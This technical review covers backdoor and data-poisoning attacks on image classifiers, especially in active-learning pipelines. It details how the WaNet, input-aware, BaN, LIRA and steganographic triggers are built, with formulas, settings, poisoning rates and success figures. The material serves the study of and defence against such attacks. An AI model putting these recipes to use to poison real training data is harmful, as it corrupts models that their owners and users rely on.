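# Backdoor attacks with changing triggers on active learning and other data-poisoning pipelines

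## How active learning works and where poisoned data can enter

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds. After each round, a scoring rule uses the model's current predictions to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. A backdoor attack is a kind of data poisoning in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data. The finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger. The trigger is a certain pattern or distortion.

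In active learning, a model trains only on the examples selected for labelling, rather than on the whole dataset as in conventional training, so a poisoned image in the unlabelled data has no effect if it is never labelled. The earliest backdoor attacks used the same trigger in every poisoned image. Later attackers varied the trigger between images or training rounds, largely to evade detectors that search for a repeated pattern.

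### One round of active learning

Labeling data is the expensive part of many machine-learning projects. For example, marking the individual phonemes in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

In pool-based active learning, the more common set-up in applied work, the system starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. For images, one round goes like this:

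1. Train the model on the labelled set.
2. Run the model on every image in the pool and score each one. The scoring rule is the acquisition function.
3. Select the images that the rule ranks highest. These form the queried batch.
4. Have people label the batch.
5. Move the batch out of the pool and into the labelled set, then retrain.

The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out or accuracy stops improving. *k-Volume* (2026) defines the pool update as $U_t = U_{t-1} \setminus Q_t$, where $U_t$ is the pool after round $t$ and $Q_t$ is the batch that people labelled in that round. Unselected images stay in the pool and the retrained model scores them again, so a poisoned image that is not selected in the first round can still enter training in a later one.

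Settles illustrates the benefit of active learning with a toy problem of 400 points from two overlapping clouds. A simple classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 randomly chosen points, and 0.9 when trained on 30 points chosen for their closeness to its decision boundary. The gain on real text was smaller. After 30 labels, a classifier sorting baseball posts from hockey posts scored 0.81 with active selection and 0.73 with random selection.

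In stream-based active learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the system immediately decides whether to request a label or discard the example, often by comparing its score with a threshold. A poisoned image in a pool has to outrank other images for a limited number of places, while one in a stream with a threshold only has to meet that threshold but is considered only once.

### Three scoring rules

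Suppose the model gives image $x$ a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$, and write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the largest and second-largest of these. Three common acquisition functions measure how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_{(1)}$$

$$\text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For least confidence and entropy, the highest scores go to the labellers. Margin works the other way round, since a small gap between the top two classes means an uncertain prediction, so the smallest margins go first. Here are two invented predictions over three classes:

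| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Image B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.07 |

If the budget covers one more label, the margin rule picks A, where cat and dog are nearly tied. The other two rules pick B, where the probability is spread over all three classes. A poisoned image can likewise rank high under one rule and low under another.

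All three rules are still in use. *TypiCore* (2026), a study of active learning on time series, lists them as its uncertainty-based methods, and Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor attack against each in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. Attackers can exploit the preference for uncertain examples. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, describes earlier work in which poisoned examples placed on the decision boundary were likely to be selected for labelling.

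### A white square as a backdoor

The simplest trigger in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, is a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of the picture. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the square covers 9 of a picture's 1,024 pixels. An attacker who wants the model to classify pictures as "airplane" pastes the square onto some pictures of cats, frogs and ships, labels them all "airplane", and mixes them into the training data. Only the square predicts "airplane" in these pictures, so training strengthens the link between the square and that label. The trained model still labels a picture of a truck correctly, but labels it "airplane" if the square is added.

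In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a handwritten-digit classifier by adding one or several bright pixels to the corner of training images and relabelling them. With the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then poisoned a road-sign detector using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and it classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The detector also misclassified a real stop sign near their office when they put a Post-it note on it.

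These are dirty-label attacks, because the attacker changes the labels as well as the images. The false labels can expose the poisoned images, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits, and anyone who looked at them could see that they were mislabelled.

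In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label. To target the airplane class, for example, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of airplanes. This mostly fails if the images are not altered in any other way. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, only one target class passed 50% success, even at a 25% poisoning rate. The model can already recognise an airplane by its wings, so it learns little about the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the airplanes harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the trigger would be easier to learn than the usual cues. They either used an image-generating network to blend each image slightly towards another class or added small perturbations designed to cause errors.

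Clean labels matter more in active learning than elsewhere because a person labels each image after it is selected. An outsider who can only upload images cannot label a frog as an airplane. The labeller will mark it "frog", even if the image has an odd white square on it.

### Before or after selection

An attacker who runs the whole training process, as in BadNets, already has access to the data. Any other attacker has to get poisoned data into the active learning loop. One entry point is the starting labelled set, though Zhi and colleagues point out that altering it usually takes insider access. The two entry points of most interest are just before and just after the selection step.

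Pre-query poisoning puts altered images into the unlabelled pool, and many are never selected for training. Zhi and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 pool with a faint wave pattern and ran ten rounds of selection. Before they tuned the images to make selection more likely, 29.1% of the poisoned images entered training under the entropy rule, 14.6% under the margin rule and 7.6% under random choice.

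Post-query poisoning alters images that the acquisition function has already selected, so all of them go into training. The attacker needs access to the batch between selection and retraining, which a dishonest labelling contractor might have. Mendez uses this method for most of the thesis but concedes that real attackers usually lack this access. Results from post-query experiments are best read as showing the effect of poisoned images on training, since the experiments assume that the attacker can get them into the training set.

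### What "1% poisoned" means

The poisoning rate is a share of some set, and studies differ on which one. Mendez's CIFAR-10 experiments give convenient numbers. They start with 1,200 labelled images and a pool of 47,400, and the longest runs query 1,500 images in each of 15 rounds, which leaves 23,700 labelled images at the end. In that set-up, 1% could mean any of these:

- 1% of the pool is 474 images, and anything from none to all of them may reach training.
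- 1% of each queried batch is 15 images a round, or 225 over the whole run, and all of them reach training.
- 1% of the final training set is 237 images.

Random selection would pick 22,500 of the 47,400 pool images, including an average of 225 of the 474 poisoned ones, which happens to match the batch figure. An acquisition function that ranked poisoned images high could select all 474, making them 2% of the final training set, while one that ranked them low could select none. With 15 poisoned images a round, the poisoned share of the training set rises from 0.56% after the first round to 0.95% after the last.

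Zhi and colleagues state their poisoning rates as shares of the pool. Mendez states them as shares of the pool for pre-query poisoning and of the batch for post-query poisoning, so two results labeled "1%" in the same thesis can involve different numbers of poisoned training images.

### Measuring success and damage

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it over all test images. Turner and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, which is better practice because a model can label those images correctly without a backdoor. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor scores 10% if those images are included and 0% if they are excluded. An attack that converts half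 of the other images scores 55% if they are included and 50% if they are excluded. The difference is trivial for an attack near 100% but not for a weak one. In one ten-class experiment by Zhi and colleagues, a trigger's success rate stayed around 10% throughout, and they concluded that the trigger was not moving images out of their original classes.

The clean accuracy drop is how much poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on untouched test images. Attackers want it near zero, since a visible loss would make the model's owner suspicious. An average can hide a larger drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger on road signs, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

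Attack success rate and clean accuracy do not measure how easily a person or a detector would find the poisoned images. A bright white square, which a person could easily see, can still be a trigger with a high success rate and no drop in clean accuracy.

### Fixed triggers and changing ones

A fixed trigger is one pattern applied identically to every poisoned image in every round. Researchers use "dynamic" for several kinds of changing trigger, and the kind affects what a defender can look for.

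A warping trigger bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws one random map of small displacements and applies it to all the backdoor images, in training and at test time. Although the map is fixed, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and warped pictures varies from image to image. Shifting a patch of plain blue sky leaves it looking the same, while the same shift across the edge of a wing alters many pixels.

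An attacker can also compute the pattern from the image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) defines such a trigger as $t = g(x)$, where the generator $g$ is a neural network that takes in the image $x$ and outputs a pattern to add to it. The paper's strict version also requires that different images yield clearly different patterns, and that a pattern made for one image not work on another. WaNet fails the second condition because its single map works on any image. A defender who recovered that map would have the whole trigger, whereas recovering one input-aware pattern would reveal the trigger for only one image.

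Both are per-sample triggers, meaning the pixel changes differ from one image to the next. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) also uses per-sample triggers, which come either from a preset random distribution or from a generator fed with random noise. These triggers vary independently of what the picture shows.

A per-round trigger changes from one training round to the next. Mendez either raises the trigger's strength in equal steps, reaching a fifth of its final strength in round 3 of 15, or plants a different piece of the trigger in each round and tests with all the pieces together. Within a round, the pattern may be identical on every poisoned image. The two kinds of change can also be combined, as in a warp that grows stronger each round.

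Whether a trigger changes is separate from whether the attacker optimised it. An adaptive trigger is one the attacker has fitted to a model by searching for the pattern that works best against it. The input-aware generator is adaptive, and its patterns change with every image. WaNet's random map also changes pixels differently in every image, but it is not adaptive. An attacker can also optimise a pattern once and paste it unaltered onto every image. Mendez describes an earlier attack on active learning in which the attackers trained a generator with up to 520,000 queries to the victim model, then put one trigger on all the poisoned images. That trigger is adaptive but fixed, so a detector can look for the same kind of repetition as with the white square, though the trigger may be much fainter.

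## Experiments in which the attacker also controls training

Most of the per-sample triggers that researchers use as benchmarks date from 2020 and 2021. Their designers usually assumed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker trains a classifier and gives the finished model to a customer. That attacker can poison different images on every pass through the data, change the loss (the quantity that training minimises), or train a trigger generator alongside the classifier. Someone who uploads images to an active learner's pool can't do any of these things. With a single target class, the original success rates were all above 98%, but some were much lower when other researchers repeated the attacks with less control over training or on larger photographs.

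### How WaNet bends an image

Nguyen and Tran chose warping for WaNet because people are good at spotting a foreign object in a picture and bad at noticing small changes of shape. They make the warp in four steps:

1. Lay a grid of $k \times k$ control points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one for a horizontal shift and one for a vertical shift.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength $s$, which makes $s$ the average size of the shifts.
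3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, so that every pixel gets its own shift.
4. Cut back any shift that would reach past the edge of the image.

The result is the warping field $M$:

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the division in step 2, the arrow is the interpolation and $\phi$ is the trimming. To poison an image $x$, the attacker computes $\mathcal{W}(x, M)$, in which each pixel takes its colour from a slightly shifted position in the original.

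A larger $k$ makes the warp more intricate, and a larger $s$ makes it stronger. Nguyen and Tran judged the effect almost invisible with $k$ below 6 and $s$ below 0.75, and settled on $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$. With a 4×4 grid, 32 random numbers determine the trigger. Weaker warps were less successful because the poisoned images looked so much like clean ones that their false labels acted like ordinary labelling mistakes in training.

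Later papers disagree on whether WaNet's trigger is the same for every image. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses it as an example of an image-specific trigger, while *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists it as input-agnostic. The warp itself is input-agnostic, since the formula for $M$ does not depend on $x$, and only its effect on the pixels varies. The choice of field hardly affects attack success, which averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21 points across eight CIFAR-10 models, each with its own random field.

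### The noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained on only clean and warped images. Attack success was high, but the network had learned to recognize the pixel-level traces that warping leaves, not the particular warp. This made the models easy to detect with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that can push any image into one class.

Their remedy was to add decoys. In the noise mode, they warp some training images with a randomly altered version of $M$ and keep the correct labels. The decoys contain the same kind of traces as the poisoned images, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the network has to learn $M$ itself. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the training program picks one of three options:

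$$(x, y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\ y) & \text{with probability } 1 - \rho_a - \rho_n \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M),\ c) & \text{with probability } \rho_a \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M + \text{noise}),\ y) & \text{with probability } \rho_n \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the target class. Nguyen and Tran set $\rho_a$ to 0.1 and $\rho_n$ to 0.2, which gives two decoys for every poisoned image.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, point out that the original WaNet runs the attack during training. The 10% is therefore the chance that an image carries the trigger on a given pass, rather than the share of images in a fixed poisoned set, and the selection changes from pass to pass. Over 50 passes, an average image would carry the trigger five times, and only about 0.5% of images would never carry it. An attacker who supplies a dataset once must choose one version of each image. Some researchers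 still use the original procedure. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), the training program generates both the poisoned images and the decoys during training.

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which they sorted into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes such as smiling).

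| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on decoys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

The last column matters most for the noise mode. The networks classified the decoys almost as well as clean images. If they had responded to any warp, they would have assigned the decoys to the target class.

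The attack was less successful in the harder all-to-all version, in which the trigger makes the model label each image as the next class in the list after its true one. It succeeded 93.36% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 78.58% on CelebA. The warp still worked 96% of the time when Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 backdoor images on a screen and photographed them with a phone.

### Later experiments with WaNet

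Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found from WaNet's code that the attack needed less control than its designers had assumed. It altered the training images and labels but not the loss, the training schedule or the model structure, so Huang and colleagues re-implemented it as plain data poisoning.

The original settings suited only small images. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 224×224-pixel photographs, a 4×4 grid gave an attack success rate of 6.87%, even though Huang and colleagues had doubled the strength to 1 and left out the noise mode. Success rose to 14.98% with a 32×32 grid, 91.69% with 128×128 and 96.22% with 224×224. The 224×224 grid has one control point per pixel, so each pixel shifts at random and the warp loses the smoothness that made WaNet hard to see. Adding the noise mode to this version cut success to 31.72%,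 probably because the trigger was now also random pixel-by-pixel shifting, which made the decoys hard to tell apart from the poisoned images.

On small images, data poisoning can be enough for WaNet to succeed without control of training. Zhao and Wressnegger applied WaNet once to the GTSRB training set, poisoning 10% of the images with the original grid size and strength, and then trained two different networks in the usual way. Attack success was 99.92% on one and 99.44% on the other, with clean accuracy of 95.94% and 97.09%, respectively.

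The results in *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, are much less favourable. WaNet reached at most 59% success at the highest poisoning rate tested, where the BadNets patch reached 99%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, WaNet reached at most 12%. Differences in data and implementation probably explain much of the gap with Zhao and Wressnegger. The low-rate result is more relevant to active learning, where an outsider can expect to contribute only a small part of the training set.

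WaNet can also lower clean accuracy more than the original table suggests. *TARE* (2026) includes five WaNet runs on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older network design, at a 10% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy before any repair ranged from 71.8% to 87.9%, while unpoisoned networks trained on the same schedule averaged about 89%. The training schedule seems to be partly responsible. Fine-tuning on clean data recovered an average of 8.4 points for these models but only 0.8 for poisoned models trained on a different schedule, though with five runs both averages are very uncertain.

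The three-way mix of clean images, poisoned images and decoys is still used on newer models. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), the attacker applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trains only a short prompt. On classes included in training, the attack's success rate ranged from 80.07% for photographs of textures to 98.68% for aircraft. On classes left out of training, it ranged from 44.36% for satellite images to 98.44% for flowers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) instead uses WaNet as ordinary data poisoning. Its 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 models have poisoning rates between 5% and 50%, and each model has one warping field, fixed by a random seed.

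### A trigger computed from each image

In the input-aware attack, which Nguyen and Tran published a year before WaNet, the trigger really does depend on the image. A generator network compresses the image and expands the result into a coloured pattern $g(x)$. A second network produces a mask $m$, which controls where the pattern appears and how strongly. The poisoned image is

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + g(x) \odot m$$

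where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Nguyen and Tran train the mask network first and freeze it. They then train the pattern generator and the classifier together for about 600 passes through the data, so each adapts to the other.

Left to itself, the generator would settle on a single pattern that works on everything, which is just a fixed trigger. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with a diversity loss, computed on pairs of images $x$ and $x'$:

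$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

Suppose the distance between two images is 10. If their patterns are 1 apart, the loss is 10, and if their patterns are 5 apart, the loss is 2. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the generator towards different patterns for different images.

Even if the patterns differ, any of them could still work on any image. To prevent this, the program uses a cross-trigger mode on a tenth of the training draws, adding the pattern made for one image to another and keeping the second image's correct label. Another tenth of the draws are ordinary poisoned images with the target label. The classifier therefore has to distinguish a pattern on the image it was made for from a pattern made for a different image.

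Nguyen and Tran removed these two components on CIFAR-10, separately and then together. Without the cross-trigger mode, attack success stayed high, but accuracy on images with a mismatched trigger (cross-trigger accuracy) fell to about 10%, so one image's trigger worked on the rest. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image, and the classifier had to give identical triggered images both the target label and their correct labels. Training failed, and clean accuracy, attack success and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at 10%. With both components removed, training worked again, but the attack behaved like BadNets.

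The full attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy with another image's trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

A trigger made for one image therefore mostly fails on another, though on CIFAR-10 a mismatched trigger still lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Accuracy on images with mismatched triggers rose from 80% to 93% as Nguyen and Tran increased the share of cross-trigger examples from 2.5% to 50%.

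Neither network was trained on the test images, so the classifier had learned a general rule for matching patterns to images rather than memorising pairs. The patterns are easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural.

Joint training is avoidable here too. Zhao and Wressnegger trained the generator in advance, used it to poison 10% of GTSRB, and then trained new classifiers on the poisoned data. Attack success was 100% on one network and 99.99% on the other, with clean accuracy of 97.10% and 97.62%. Such an attacker still needs suitable images and the computing power to train a generator, but not access to the victim's training run.

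### Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN

Salem, Wen and colleagues tested three more designs in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. All three use a small square patch, as BadNets does, but vary its contents and location.

Random Backdoor is the simplest of these attacks. For each poisoned image, the attacker fills the patch with random pixel values and places it at one of four preset positions. Because the pattern keeps changing, the network presumably learns to associate any patch of random pixels in those positions with the target class. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 10,000-image sample of CelebA. Clean accuracy matched that of an unpoisoned model on MNIST (99%) and CelebA (70%), and was less than two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.

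The Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) is a small network that turns random noise into a trigger patch. The attacker trains it together with the classifier. In each step, the attacker makes one triggered copy of every image in the batch, updates the classifier on the clean and triggered versions, and updates BaN on the triggered ones. At least half of the classifier's training images therefore carry a trigger. The attack again succeeded about 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was the same as for unpoisoned models, at 99% on MNIST, 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CelebA.

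BaN has no equivalent of the diversity loss, and on MNIST its patches looked very similar. Salem and colleagues made them visibly different by adding a dropout layer, which randomly switches off part of the network's output. Attack success and clean accuracy stayed the same. A generator can therefore produce nearly fixed triggers unless its designer makes them vary.

The attacker may also want several target classes. With Random Backdoor and BaN, the position of the patch has to indicate the class, so each class needs its own region of the image. The conditional version, c-BaN, takes the target class as an extra input and produces patches specific to that class, so patches for different classes can appear in the same positions. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets, all three methods had success rates close to 100%. Clean accuracy was 92% for Random Backdoor and c-BaN and 92.1% for BaN,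 compared with 92.4% for an unpoisoned model.

For c-BaN on CIFAR-10, going from 4 to 16 possible positions for the trigger patch made no difference, but allowing it anywhere in the image significantly reduced both attack success and clean accuracy. The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, c-BaN reached 100% success with 30% of the training data poisoned, and success declined when less was poisoned.

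Salem and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the attacker controls training. Random Backdoor never needed this assumption, since the attacker can prepare the patches in advance. For BaN and c-BaN, they trained the generators against CIFAR-10 models, converted the coloured patches to grey, pasted them onto MNIST digits and trained a new digit classifier normally. The attacks still succeeded 100% of the time, and the necessary poisoning rate fell to about 10%, probably because a finished generator gives the classifier a stable target to learn, while one still in training keeps changing its patches.

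### Optimising the trigger and the classifier together

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) takes joint training furthest. Its generator adds a faint pattern $g_\xi(x)$ to the whole image, so the triggered image is $T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x)$. The pattern changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon = 0.005$, which is about one brightness step out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

They treat the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to find classifier weights $\theta$ that do well on clean and triggered images alike:

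$$\min_\theta \sum_i \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is the loss on triggered images, with $\eta(y_i)$ as the label the attacker wants. The inner problem defines $\xi^*(\theta)$ as the generator weights that fool the current classifier best, within the limit $\epsilon$:

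$$\xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big)$$

The best trigger changes whenever the classifier does. Updating both at every step can make training stall, so Doan and colleagues update the trigger generator only once per pass through the data. After 50 passes, they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier, using clean images and images with the finished trigger.

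Doan and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both to 0.5 and put every image through both terms, so clean and triggered images have equal weight in the classifier's training. This is in effect a 50% poisoning rate, far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve. LIRA's attack success was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet (64×64 photographs in 200 classes), and its clean accuracy was 99%, 94%, 99% and 58% respectively. In their tests of WaNet on the same datasets, attack success was 98% or 99% and clean accuracy was within a percentage point of LIRA's.

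LIRA's attack success on Tiny ImageNet fell to 59% in the all-to-all version, which aims to move each image to the next class in the list. The drop is weak evidence about the trigger, because the network has to recognise an image's real class before it can move the image to the next one, and it classified only 58% of clean images correctly.

Unlike the input-aware attack, LIRA has no term that forces the patterns to differ or stops one image's pattern from working on another. The patterns can vary from image to image because the generator takes the image as input, but the attack does not depend on this variation. Doan and colleagues' later attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, also aims to make poisoned and clean images look alike in the network's internal representation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) lists Wasserstein Backdoor among the attacks that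 require access to the victim's training.

### A hidden string as the trigger

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a per-sample trigger for an attacker who can only poison data. They argued that the input-aware attack is much less of a threat in practice because it needs control of the training loss.

The method comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in other material. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and outputs a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. A decoder network learns to read the string back. The two networks are trained together on clean images, without the victim's classifier. The string stays the same, but the encoder fits it to each image, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. The attacker then gives the encoded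 images the target label and adds them to the dataset, and the victim trains on it as usual.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 classes of ImageNet with 100,000 training images, and on photographs of 100 celebrities from a face-recognition dataset. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on faces. Clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet and from 97.3% to 96.5% on faces. A BadNets patch did about equally well, with 99.7% success on ImageNet and 100% on faces. On both datasets, success stayed above 95% with 2% of the data poisoned (2,000 images for ImageNet).

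The encoder also worked across datasets. An encoder trained on faces achieved 99.4% success on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet achieved 99.5% on faces. An attacker could therefore prepare the trigger without the victim's images. The comparison in *SoK* again reported lower success rates, at most 90% at the highest poisoning rate and 50% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, but these were well above WaNet's 59% and 12%.

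Li and colleagues also tested whether a trigger made for one image would work on another. With swapped triggers, the attack's success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but was 98.1% on faces, possibly because faces resemble each other so closely.

### Which attacks need control of training

Surveys and defence papers often sort attacks by how much control their designers gave the attacker. *IBD-PSC* (2024) lists the steganographic attack as poisoning only, and WaNet and the input-aware attack as training-controlled. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) groups WaNet with LIRA and Wasserstein Backdoor. Huang et al. and Zhao and Wressnegger made WaNet and the input-aware attack work with poisoned data alone, so the training-controlled label describes the original experiments better than it describes what these two attacks require.

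All seven attacks are dirty-label attacks in the experiments above, including those that need no control of training. Anyone who submits images to an active learner therefore still faces the obstacles of labelling and selection. The table covers only control of the training procedure.

| Attack | Attacker's role in the main experiments | Does it need control of training? |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Runs training and redraws the poisoned images on each pass | No, but success with data alone varies widely with image size, settings and poisoning rate |
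| Input-aware | Trains the generator and classifier together | No, if the attacker trains the generator beforehand |
| Random Backdoor | Runs training with random patches | No |
| BaN | Trains the generator and classifier together | No, if the attacker trains the generator beforehand |
| c-BaN | Trains the generator and classifier together | No, if the attacker trains the generator beforehand |
| LIRA | Optimises the trigger and classifier together | Yes, as designed |
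| Steganographic | Supplies poisoned images and labels only | No |

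## Experiments in which the attacker supplies only data

An attacker who only supplies data prepares each poisoned image once and can't influence how the victim trains on it. In the experiments in this section, the victim trains on the whole dataset, including every poisoned image. Triggers that vary between images have not generally made these attacks more successful than fixed triggers have. The attack that needed the fewest poisoned images uses one fixed pattern derived from a formula.

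### Attack success at different poisoning rates

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 attacks on four image datasets and four network designs, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The attacks include BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack, the steganographic attack and Blended, which mixes the same faint picture into every poisoned image.

In some of these tests, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. For BadNets, Blended and the steganographic attack, the *BackdoorBench* code produces a poisoned dataset and then trains a model on it normally. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, it trains the model as part of the attack, as does the code for LIRA. Abbasi and colleagues classify WaNet and the input-aware attack as dataset poisoning, but the *BackdoorBench* results for these two don't show what an attacker who only uploads images could achieve.

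Without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate. The main paper plots these results but doesn't list the numbers, so *SoK* is still the better source of numbers for WaNet and the steganographic attack at low rates.

More poison can weaken an attack if the victim later fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset. Attack success in this setting first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. When Wu and colleagues examined the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the model poisoned at a 5% rate already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and also damaged the backdoor. A 10% rate poisons the entire target class in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The model therefore had no clean examples of that class to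 learn from, which may account for most of the lost accuracy.

The choice of images to poison also matters, at least at low poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues scored the training images with a clean model, using measures much like the three acquisition functions, and poisoned the most uncertain ones. At a 1% rate, images with small margins and randomly chosen images generally worked better than images with low confidence or high entropy. At 10%, the choice mostly made little difference. In an earlier version of the paper, *BackdoorBench* (2024), random choice worked best in most cases. An active learner that uses entropy or least confidence may therefore favour images that are less effective when poisoned. This evidence is indirect, because the scores describe the images before poisoning and all four attacks in the test changed the labels.

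### Why a varying trigger may need more examples

With a fixed trigger, every poisoned image contains the same cue, but with a varying trigger, each image contains only one of several cues, and the network has to learn what they have in common.

In a simplified model, each training image pushes the network's weights in some direction. If 20 poisoned images push equally hard, their combined push is 20 times that of one image when they all push in the same direction, but only about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, times as large when the directions are unrelated. Real triggers fall somewhere in between, because even a fixed trigger sits on a different picture each time, and changing triggers can still have something in common. WaNet's images share one warping field, and the steganographic attack's images share one hidden string.

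Wu and colleagues measured how consistent the gradients were across images by dividing, for each weight, the squared mean of the gradient by its variance. Under the Blended attack, gradients were much more consistent across poisoned images than across clean ones, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned images' shared target class, which images with a varying trigger would also have. However, they ran this test only on Blended, which uses a fixed pattern, so it doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the shared class.

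At a 10% poisoning rate, small changes to the weights sharply raised the loss on images poisoned by WaNet, the input-aware attack or the steganographic attack. Most fixed triggers were less sensitive to these changes, which Wu and colleagues think partly explains why they generalise well. BadNets was an exception, as its fixed patch was just as sensitive as those three attacks. Models also took longer to learn BadNets images than clean images, but they usually learned images with other fixed triggers faster than clean ones. This is probably because random changes to the training images, such as cropping, disrupt a tiny patch more easily than a pattern that covers the whole image.

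The attacks' success also depended on the network design. VGG19, which lacks the shortcut connections of newer designs, was generally less vulnerable to the steganographic attack, WaNet and an attack that reduces the number of colours in each image. The BadNets patch worked especially well on it. This fits the idea that varying triggers are harder to learn, though the triggers in the other three attacks are also much fainter than the BadNets patch.

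The attack success figures only partly support the explanation. The steganographic attack still worked well with 2,000 poisoned ImageNet images, so variation did little visible harm to the attack at that number. In *SoK*, the steganographic attack did far better than WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning rate, but both triggers vary by image, so variation alone can't account for the gap.

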